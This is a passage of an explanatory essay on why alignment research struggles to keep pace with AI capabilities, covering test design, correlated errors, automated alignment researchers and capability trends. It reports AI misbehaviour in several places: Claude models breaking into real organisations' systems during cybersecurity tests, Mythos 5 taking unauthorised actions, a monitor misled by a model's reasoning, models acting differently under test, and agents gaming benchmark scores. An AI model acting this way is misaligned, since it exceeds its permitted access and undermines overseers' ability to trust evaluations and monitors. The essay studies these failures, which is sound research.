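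These arguments are largely compatible. Yudkowsky could be right that present methods would fail, and Irving right that researchers can find better ones in time. Irving's examples are better evidence that researchers can discover obstacles than that they can overcome them, because researchers have known about obfuscated arguments for years without finding a good solution. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and pioneered training from human feedback, is between the two. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superhuman AI.

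Resolution plans to use AI heavily in its theoretical work, partly because a computer can check a proof. This could give some alignment research a feedback loop as fast and reliable as the one for proofs about software. But people would still have to judge whether a real superhuman AI resembled the mathematical description used in the proof.

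## Why the final test of alignment cannot simply be run

The fourth premise is that nobody can safely test whether a superhuman AI is aligned by deploying it and watching what it does. This would be the surest test, because researchers would no longer have to guess whether results from small models carry over. But an AI capable enough to make the test informative might also do irreversible harm.

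### Direct feedback and safe feedback

Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A doctor who gives a new drug to a patient learns directly whether it works, but the patient may die. An experiment in a petri dish endangers nobody, but the result may not hold in people. Griffin argues that capabilities researchers have better options between these extremes than alignment researchers do.

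A company that wants an AI to run a business profitably can start with accounting problems that have known answers, then let the AI manage a simulated shop, then a real shop with a small budget, and eventually a whole division. Each step is a more direct test of what the company wants, and each puts more money at risk. But if the shop goes bankrupt, the company can try again. Even work that is hard to judge by itself, such as a document about company culture, may eventually affect profits. Griffin claims only that getting this feedback isn't what makes the training dangerous. The training could still be unsafe, because it could produce a capable but misaligned system.

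Alignment researchers can't release a misaligned superhuman AI, observe the catastrophe and then correct its training. They could train an AI to produce alignment research that experts like, but the experts might like research that is wrong. Griffin thinks automated alignment research can keep up with capabilities only if researchers find tasks with feedback that is reasonably safe and direct.

Besides the danger, another obstacle is that testing happens while people still decide whether to release an AI, change it or shut it down. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, compares AI developers to King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how his daughters behaved while he still ruled it. An AI that behaves well during testing might behave differently once it has a real chance to take control.

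Volkswagen's diesel engines similarly turned on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators discovered this partly by testing the cars on real roads. But nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over, and an AI may recognise a fake one. Current models' evaluation awareness is a mild form of this problem.

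If researchers catch a model lying less often after they change its training, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned to lie only when nobody is likely to notice. Karnofsky points out that even the second outcome would be useful wherever people check often.

### Combining indirect evidence

Without a direct test, developers have to infer safety from proxies. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment. It estimates the probability that a new model isn't scheming, meaning it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment can justify releasing the model only if it shows a low risk and is accurate.

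Researchers first have to decide what each result implies. Suppose they train a small model to hide a goal, then find the goal with an interpretability method. They still have to judge how much this should reassure them about a larger model that may have developed a hidden goal without anyone intending it. Bowkis and colleagues count this judgment among the hard-to-supervise tasks.

Someone then has to combine the results, and can reach the wrong conclusion even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Together, the papers would be very reassuring if they were independent, but they might all assume the same theory of how models acquire their characters. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

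Two tests are enough to show the size of the problem. Suppose each test misses 10% of misaligned models. The share that gets past both is

share missed by both = 0.10 × share of the first test's misses that the second also misses

If the tests' errors are independent, the second test misses 10% of the misaligned models that got past the first, so 1% of misaligned models get past both. If the tests miss exactly the same models, 10% get past both and the second test adds nothing. The last column below assumes that, before testing, a new model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that the tests never flag an aligned model.

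| Share of the first test's misses that the second also misses | Misaligned models that pass both tests | Chance that a model is misaligned after passing both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 10% | 2.4% |

A developer who wrongly assumed independent errors could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. To measure how much the errors overlap, researchers would need many models they know are misaligned. With 1,000 of them, each test would miss about 100, and both would miss about 10 if the errors were independent. With 20, each test would miss about two, which is too few to learn much from. Researchers also made most known misaligned models on purpose, and the tests' errors might overlap differently on faults that occur naturally.

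Adding more tests makes the assumption of independence more important. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide.

Dung and Mai also examined seven real alignment techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses but differ in useful ways. Their analysis was theoretical and did not cover evals.

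A less accurate test can therefore be more useful if it makes different mistakes. In the two-test example, replacing an identical second test with an independent one that misses 30% of misaligned models would reduce the share that gets past both from 10% to 3%.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect correlated errors in alignment research. Researchers share assumptions and methods, and reviewers share biases. AI agents that do research may also share training data and even parameters. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time.

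They also expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to find. If developers train AI on reviewers' approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that people rarely would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

Bowkis and colleagues note that later experiments correct such errors less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. In alignment, the correction may also come too late. Researchers who know they have failed to align a model can tell the company not to release it, but if they wrongly believe they have succeeded, the company may release it, and they may discover the mistake only from the harm the model does.

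Outside reviewers can catch some overconfidence earlier. In October 2025 METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR found the report's reasoning mostly clear, but thought Anthropic had not been precise enough about which tasks the claim covered. It therefore thought some of Anthropic's conclusions about the model's behaviour and how reliably people could monitor it might be overconfident.

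### Aligning an AI researcher first

Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust to do it well, rather than having to align a superhuman AI directly. They could understand the model's work because it would be in their own field. If people can work out how to align superhuman AI, such a model should be able to as well. Leike also expects models to reach this level through many small improvements, so developers can improve their safeguards along the way.

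This plan replaces one dangerous test with a series of safer ones. Small steps help as long as people can notice a mistake and recover from it, but the risks can accumulate. If each assessment had a 2% chance of wrongly approving a misaligned model, and these errors were independent, the chance of at least one such error in ten assessments would be about 18%. A misaligned model could also sabotage the research that people use to assess its successor.

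Hubinger (2025), who also works at Anthropic, endorses the plan in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* but doesn't think it lets people avoid the hardest problems. Hubinger points out that developers have to align the automated researcher itself, which may require solving some of those problems first. People may still be doing much of the research when the problems arise. And if companies are racing one another, the automated researcher may not have enough time.

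Hubinger considers current models fairly well aligned, but doesn't think this is much evidence about later ones. The misaligned models that researchers had found were easy to recognise because they wrote down their bad reasons, misbehaved openly and fell for invented scenarios. Researchers could therefore check whether a fix had worked. They won't be able to do this if a model's actions are too complicated for people to understand, or if the model hides its misbehaviour well. Leike accepts much of this and describes current alignment research as "on easy mode".

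Hubinger worries most about training AI on long projects in the real world, such as running a company. Such training would reward a model for gaining money and influence, and might give it lasting goals of its own. The model would then have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed those goals. As long as it behaved well, training would not correct them. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance that this would be a catastrophic problem. When the essay appeared in November 2025, developers had done little training of this kind, so the fact that no such models had appeared was weak evidence that none would.

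Leike and Hubinger therefore disagree less about today's models than about how well their good behaviour predicts that of later models. Leike's plan has a good chance of working if models become useful alignment researchers while people can still check them. If models first learn to hide misalignment, people might have to rely on an automated researcher without knowing whether they can trust it.

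Christiano, who now leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also doubts that existing methods will be enough. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that they break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Christiano counts the methods as having broken down if developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. In the remaining cases, the methods could work in principle, but developers might still apply them badly.

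Christiano expects many of the methods to fail together. Very capable models might learn to do whatever earns reward, no matter how researchers adjust the details of training, and every method that relies on such adjustments would then fail. Monitoring would also fail once people could no longer recognise malicious behaviour, even when another AI pointed it out.

Christiano wouldn't bet on researchers staying safe by taking small steps and learning from each failure how to prevent the next. A model that breaks into a company's systems to get a higher score and one that tries to take over a government may differ mainly in ability. Researchers would learn from the break-in that there is a problem, but they might not learn how to solve it. Christiano thinks slowing down to look for a solution would probably gain developers months or years, not decades.

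### Testing methods where the answer is known

Researchers can also test their methods on weaker models with a known problem, much as aerospace engineers test rocket parts in a vacuum chamber before a launch. These tests can show whether the methods researchers plan to use on a new AI work at all, though they don't directly show whether that AI is safe.

Many testbeds use model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes them as a way to test alignment methods where people can measure success and failure. Other testbeds imitate the gap between people and superhuman AI. For example, researchers could train a model to be honest on questions a child could mark, then see whether it stays honest on questions only a specialist could mark.

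Hubinger expects testbeds to become more important as models improve. When people can't tell whether training has worked, they will need a procedure that works the first time. The best evidence that it will work may come from trying it beforehand on model organisms.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing researchers' judgement as well as their methods. One team could hide errors in research papers, and another could look for them with help from AI. Researchers could also give AI agents the early notes from a finished project that was not in their training data, then compare the agents' conclusions with the project's.

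But Karnofsky compares tests on less capable AI to studying human medicine using only laboratory mice. A weak model may be unable to deceive people in the ways that would make a stronger one dangerous. Researchers also have to design model organisms they can evaluate, and the faults that matter most may be ones they can't. If a method misses a known flaw, it clearly has a weakness, but a method that finds the flaw may still fail on a different kind of model.

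ARC hopes to predict how a model would behave in a dangerous situation without putting it in one. Its researchers want to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does during training, then use the explanation to calculate what it would do in other situations. For a chess program, the explanation should let them estimate how often it would win from a given position with less computation than playing many games. If the program stopped trying to win in some positions, the estimate should fall for those positions.

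Researchers could ask how likely it is that an investigation of a powerful AI's actions would find something terrible. But ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest neural networks. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete.

### Learning from real incidents

Developers get some direct feedback when current models misbehave in the real world. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its products.

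The feedback was slow to arrive. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began reviewing its test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

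In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. This feedback therefore took about seven months to arrive, even though the evidence was in Anthropic's own records. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly described real systems as part of the exercise. In a fuller assessment in September, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It acknowledged that it should not have relied only on what a model said to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

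Researchers helped correct the explanation by restarting the recorded sessions at chosen points with copies of the models and changing what the models saw. Claude Opus 4.7 engaged with a real company's system in about 69% of unmodified restarts. More evidence that the company was real made little difference, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a more forceful instruction reduced it to zero. The model apparently knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission.

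By contrast, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the most serious incident, kept going when researchers strengthened the evidence that it was on the real internet. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and also set a task with no permitted solution. It had also missed the importance of a few training exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries, for example by giving up on an impossible task. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment evals, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic released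 it.

Anthropic now considers this a mistake. Researchers resumed training from a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through, using a wider range of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the new version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The original evals had measured a change in the right direction, but not precisely enough for anyone to act on it.

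The investigation also provided a real example of correlated errors, in which the same reasoning misled both the model and an AI monitor. Anthropic checked whether the monitor, which reads transcripts, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it could not see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could see that reasoning, which described the environment as simulated.

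It is harder to tell whether newer models would do better. In a simulated version of the cybersecurity task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour there is therefore weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

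The same uncertainty affects a separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and that the model then took unauthorised actions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training may explain the improvement, or the models may have recognised the test.

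Independent reviewers can take months to check a company's safety assessment. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October, and was a "relatively lightweight" review based on the report alone.

A review of another section, with much more access to Anthropic's data, followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July, almost four months earlier, had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

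Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots" and believes that current training methods can probably fix the faults behind them. The incidents are good evidence that developers can learn from real failures. But the models caused limited harm and did not try to conceal it. A more capable model that hid its actions could do much more damage in seven months.

### How far drug discovery is a guide

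Alignment researchers have no full equivalent of the clinical trials that drug companies run. Even a terrible result in a phase I trial harms only a few dozen people, but the harm from a trial of a superhuman AI might be impossible to contain in the same way. Unlike a drug, the AI could also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until it is deployed.

Alignment researchers can also copy a model, examine its internal activity, and in many experiments retrain it within hours. Doctors can't return a patient to the day before a stroke and try a different drug, but Anthropic could restart its models from just before they went wrong. Such experiments make it much easier to find out why something failed.

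Good alignment methods may also be more common than good drugs. Leike reports that simple interventions have been very effective at improving models' behaviour. A weak test works much better when many of the candidates are good. In the drug-screening example, only one in 1,000 candidates was good, so only about 1% of those that passed the fast test were good. If one in five had been good, the same test would have raised the share to about 71%. Alignment researchers might therefore manage with proxies that would be useless for finding drugs.

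But Leike's evidence comes from models that people can still understand. Nobody knows what share of those interventions would work on a superhuman AI. If Christiano's more pessimistic scenario is right, none of the existing methods would. Leike also notes that it would be easy to push a model's behaviour in a malicious direction, so a model that is easy to change won't necessarily change for the better.

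Behavioural evals are weakest on the first condition that made medical proxies trustworthy, which is that a proxy should be on the causal path to the outcome. A model's lies may come from a general tendency to deceive or from a habit limited to certain situations, and training might stop the lies in a test without changing the general tendency. Similarly, heart drugs suppressed patients' extra heartbeats without making the patients safer.

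Interpretability researchers try to measure the causes of behaviour more directly, which Hubinger sees as a way to preserve feedback loops when behaviour becomes harder to judge. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned during a test, but not necessarily at doing so without thinking about the fact that it is acting. This is a reason to develop such measurements, though researchers would still need to show that they work.

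Alignment researchers have started to meet another of the conditions by testing proxies across different kinds of treatment. For example, they found that a low rate of blackmail in a test meant little when the model had trained on very similar situations. They can do such experiments now because they can compare test scores with wider audits and real-world use.

They can keep making these comparisons as long as people can notice and correct a model's failures. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic added similar situations to its standard tests, much as researchers studied cholesterol more closely after evacetrapib failed. The fourth premise applies to models that could prevent such corrections. Christiano says nobody knows when existing methods would stop working, so developers may not recognise the first such model before deploying it.

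## Automated researchers and what keeping pace requires

The fifth premise is that researchers must solve alignment for each level of capability before AI systems reach it. This is too strict for today's models. Developers discovered in 2025 that their models would blackmail people in tests, and largely fixed the problem in later models. Alignment has to be solved in advance only for systems that could do irreversible harm or stop people from correcting them. But nobody knows which model will be the first of these, so developers have to start trying to meet that standard with earlier models.

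AI agents now do some alignment research by themselves, much faster than people can. Whether this is enough depends on how much time there is and which parts of the work the agents can do.

### Being ready in time

Alignment research keeps pace if researchers have adequate methods for each level of capability before AI reaches it. It can do this even if it moves more slowly than capabilities research. Suppose a company takes six months to reach each new level, and researchers need four months to prepare for it. Alignment research then keeps pace with two months to spare, even if the company runs a hundred capabilities experiments for every alignment experiment.

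If AI then doubles the speed of capabilities research, the next level arrives in three months. Alignment research has to become only a third faster to be ready. If it doesn't speed up, it will be one month late for the next level and two months late for the one after.

Researchers spend some of the preparation time on checks they can't hurry. Suppose a trustworthy check of an alignment method takes three weeks, perhaps because people have to read long records of a model's work, and the company releases a new model every eight weeks. If the second check has to build on the first, only two fit between releases. If the first check reveals a flaw in the method, researchers get one chance to see whether their repair worked. Running 10,000 cheap experiments in the same eight weeks wouldn't make time for a third check.

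| Time per check | Releases 4 weeks apart | Releases 8 weeks apart | Releases 16 weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4 checks | 8 checks | 16 checks |
| 3 weeks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
| 8 weeks | None | 1 check | 2 checks |

Suppose also that each method has a 50% chance of being adequate, that the check is always right, and that researchers try a new method after each failure. Their chance of finding an adequate method before the next release is then 50% with one check, 75% with two, and 97% with five.

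Quick experiments can still help by improving the methods that researchers put through the slow check. If they raised each method's chance of being adequate from 50% to 80%, two checks would give a 96% chance of success. But this works only if the quick experiments predict the result of the slow check.

The company could also check ten methods at once. This would help a great deal if the methods had unrelated weaknesses, but very little if they all failed for the same reason.

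### How quickly capabilities are growing

METR's time horizon for a model is the length of task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes humans. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that prediction seemed much too conservative.

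From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a shorter doubling time of four months. At that rate the horizon grows by nearly 40% in eight weeks.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

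Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't add the same amount of difficulty each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A doubling of task length is therefore a poor unit for the "levels" in the fifth premise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November update of the measure, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

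Progress may also be accelerating. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

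The doubling rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark results. By that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. But readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

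A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot study of a single task on which progress is very easy to measure.

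New models also arrive close together. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks before 9 November. By that date it had also published one for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that METR (2026) considers a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR's assessment of Anthropic took almost twice as long as the gap between the two system cards.

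The real deadline may be even earlier than the release date. METR examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September, and companies use their new models internally before releasing them. If a model could do serious harm from inside the company, researchers need adequate methods by the time employees start using it.

However, benchmarks may exaggerate how capable the models are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, as extrapolated from METR's figures, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

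If ordinary work is the better guide, alignment researchers have more time than the benchmarks suggest. But they can't rely on this, because a model that is mediocre at office work might still be very good at the measurable parts of capabilities research.

### Ten faults in small models

Alignment research has measurable parts too. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported how well AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced ten known faults in small open models with two to seven billion parameters. (The study also appeared under the title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.)

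A team of five agents worked on each fault. Before they started, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. An agent then chose a method and described it in a short paper, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. A monitor read the code to make sure the agent wasn't training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

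Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The agents' score on each was the share of the possible improvement they had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Here 1 is a perfect score on the benchmark. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a poor result on any one benchmark lowered it sharply. For example, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If it made no progress on the third, its overall score would be zero.

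| Fault | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a score instead of what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 152 | 67% |
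| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Harms others or acts covertly for needless advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
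| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 221 | 26% |

The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve, so Chen and colleagues also checked the results for each fault on a held-out test that the agents never saw. For prompt injection, the agents worked with attacks in ordinary text, while the held-out test hid attacks in the results returned by the model's tools. The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten faults. For a few faults, the held-out test was an unused part of a benchmark the agents had been optimising, which is easier to pass than a new test.

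They then picked one leading method for each fault and ran Petri audits designed to provoke that fault. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns. This is stronger evidence than the held-out tests, because nobody had used the audit to choose a method. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

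When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Kutasov and colleagues had found something similar when they trained Claude on situations much like those in its tests. Using several different benchmarks apparently made it harder to raise the score without changing the model's wider behaviour.

In the experiment most relevant to future models, a weaker model aligned a stronger one, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 training datasets in about 60 hours. The best resulting version of Opus 4.8 used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same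 audit, so the score is weak evidence about faults outside the ten.

### What the agents' speed is worth

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers for ideas. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults, and they averaged two and a half years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. On average, the agents' best method overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

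A team of five agents cost roughly $128 in model usage over 6.4 hours, at about $4 per agent-hour, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The researchers were at a serious disadvantage, however, because they couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and saw every score. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. The researchers might have fixed this if they had seen a first result. On the other four faults, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison between people and AI.

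The best of 150 scores is also partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three percentage points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Some agents tried to exploit this by repeating an earlier run in the hope of a better score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods that the researchers identified as cheating. Tests that played no part in choosing the method, such as the Petri audits, don't have this bias.

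The check that training hadn't damaged the models' other abilities was also fairly weak. On a test of following instructions, the models trained with the ten best methods all scored lower than the original model, and five lost between 9.5 and 12 points. All ten still passed, because the check used too few questions to reliably detect losses smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Most importantly, people had already discovered these ten faults and built benchmarks for them. Agents can't optimise against a fault nobody has noticed, or one too rare to measure. According to the study's discussion, harder faults may appear only after a model has worked on something for days. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

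At about 150 methods every two days, one team could try about 4,200 methods between releases eight weeks apart. If each test took three days, an agent running them one after another could finish only 18 in that time. More agents could run more tests in parallel, but each result would still take three days. The study therefore shows that agents can greatly shorten one kind of loop, but only a kind where people could already measure results within hours.

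### Judging which research to do

Someone also has to decide which faults to look for and which experiments are worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can help with these decisions. It gave them pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions based mostly on real projects. Four experienced researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs.

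Experts comparing pairs of research proposals agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, barely better than chance. Discussion and requiring strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs with large score differences raised it to an estimated 77%. The best model, Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of the pairs.

Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. A model that chose at random would match the experts on at least 55 of the 92 pairs (about 60%) roughly one time in 25. If ten models guessed, at least one would do this well about a third of the time. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

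Some readers objected that neither people nor models had enough time. One estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and complained that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. People also had an advantage because they could discuss their disagreements, while each model judged alone. A fairer test might narrow the gap. The original study provides a little support for this, since Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions.

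A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows whether the experts chose the better proposals. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with people's judgement, not whether the research would have succeeded. A model that matched the experts every time would also have repeated any mistakes they shared. To check the experts' choices, someone would have to carry out both projects in each pair and then perhaps wait years to see which was more useful.

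METR's latest tests also found weaknesses in judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evals and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at these tasks too. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" on designing evals, and rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

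Capabilities researchers also need judgement, so weak judgement could slow both fields. Carlsmith finds some comfort in this, because companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI better at work that is hard to evaluate. But he thinks that some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate, and that the improvement may come too late to help.

### Three types of alignment work

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work that AI might take over into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments with a given aim, as the agents did with the ten faults. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular AI system better aligned, for instance by checking its training data for examples that would teach it bad habits.

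Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks as conceptual research, although the people who run experiments usually do it. The evidence suggests this classification is right, since agents made rapid progress against benchmarks that people had chosen, but METR's staff saw little value in the evals that AI designed.

Empirical alignment research will probably be the easiest kind to automate, because it needs mostly the same skills as capabilities research. Companies are already building those skills into their models, so Cotton-Barratt sees little need for anyone else to speed this up. It would be more useful to prepare good metrics for AI agents to optimize. Otherwise, companies might soon be able to run a huge number of alignment experiments without knowing which results matter.

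Automating conceptual research would be far more valuable. An AI that did it well could work out how to automate the rest, and how confident to be in the results. But developers have no reliable signal to train such an AI on. Bowkis and colleagues warn that on tasks like this, people can accept convincing but wrong results from AI agents that aren't trying to deceive them. Cotton-Barratt also thinks speeding up this kind of automation is somewhat risky, because it could help people build dangerous technologies.

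Direct work on alignment may succeed without good measurements, because developers might know enough about what makes a model well aligned to train one, but not enough to measure how well aligned it is. In that case, choosing the model with the best score could leave them with a worse-aligned model than following the training process they trust most.

In the most ambitious version of direct work, an AI that sincerely wanted to be well aligned would help guide its own training. This would use the AI's full abilities, but developers would need to be confident that it was already aligned well enough. They would also have no guarantee that the same approach would work on the next model.

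Cotton-Barratt therefore sees empirical research and direct work mainly as ways to keep AI safe until conceptual research can catch up. This aim is more modest than solving alignment for every future system, and it fits the fifth premise well. At each level of capability, methods need only be good enough to let people prepare safely for the next level.

### Benchmarks for safety research

If researchers improve what they can check, they could try to make more alignment research checkable. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues for one large, popular benchmark of AI's ability to do safety research. Benchmarks already exist for parts of this research, such as finding hidden flaws in models, but none covers all of it. Companies have many more benchmarks for capabilities research.

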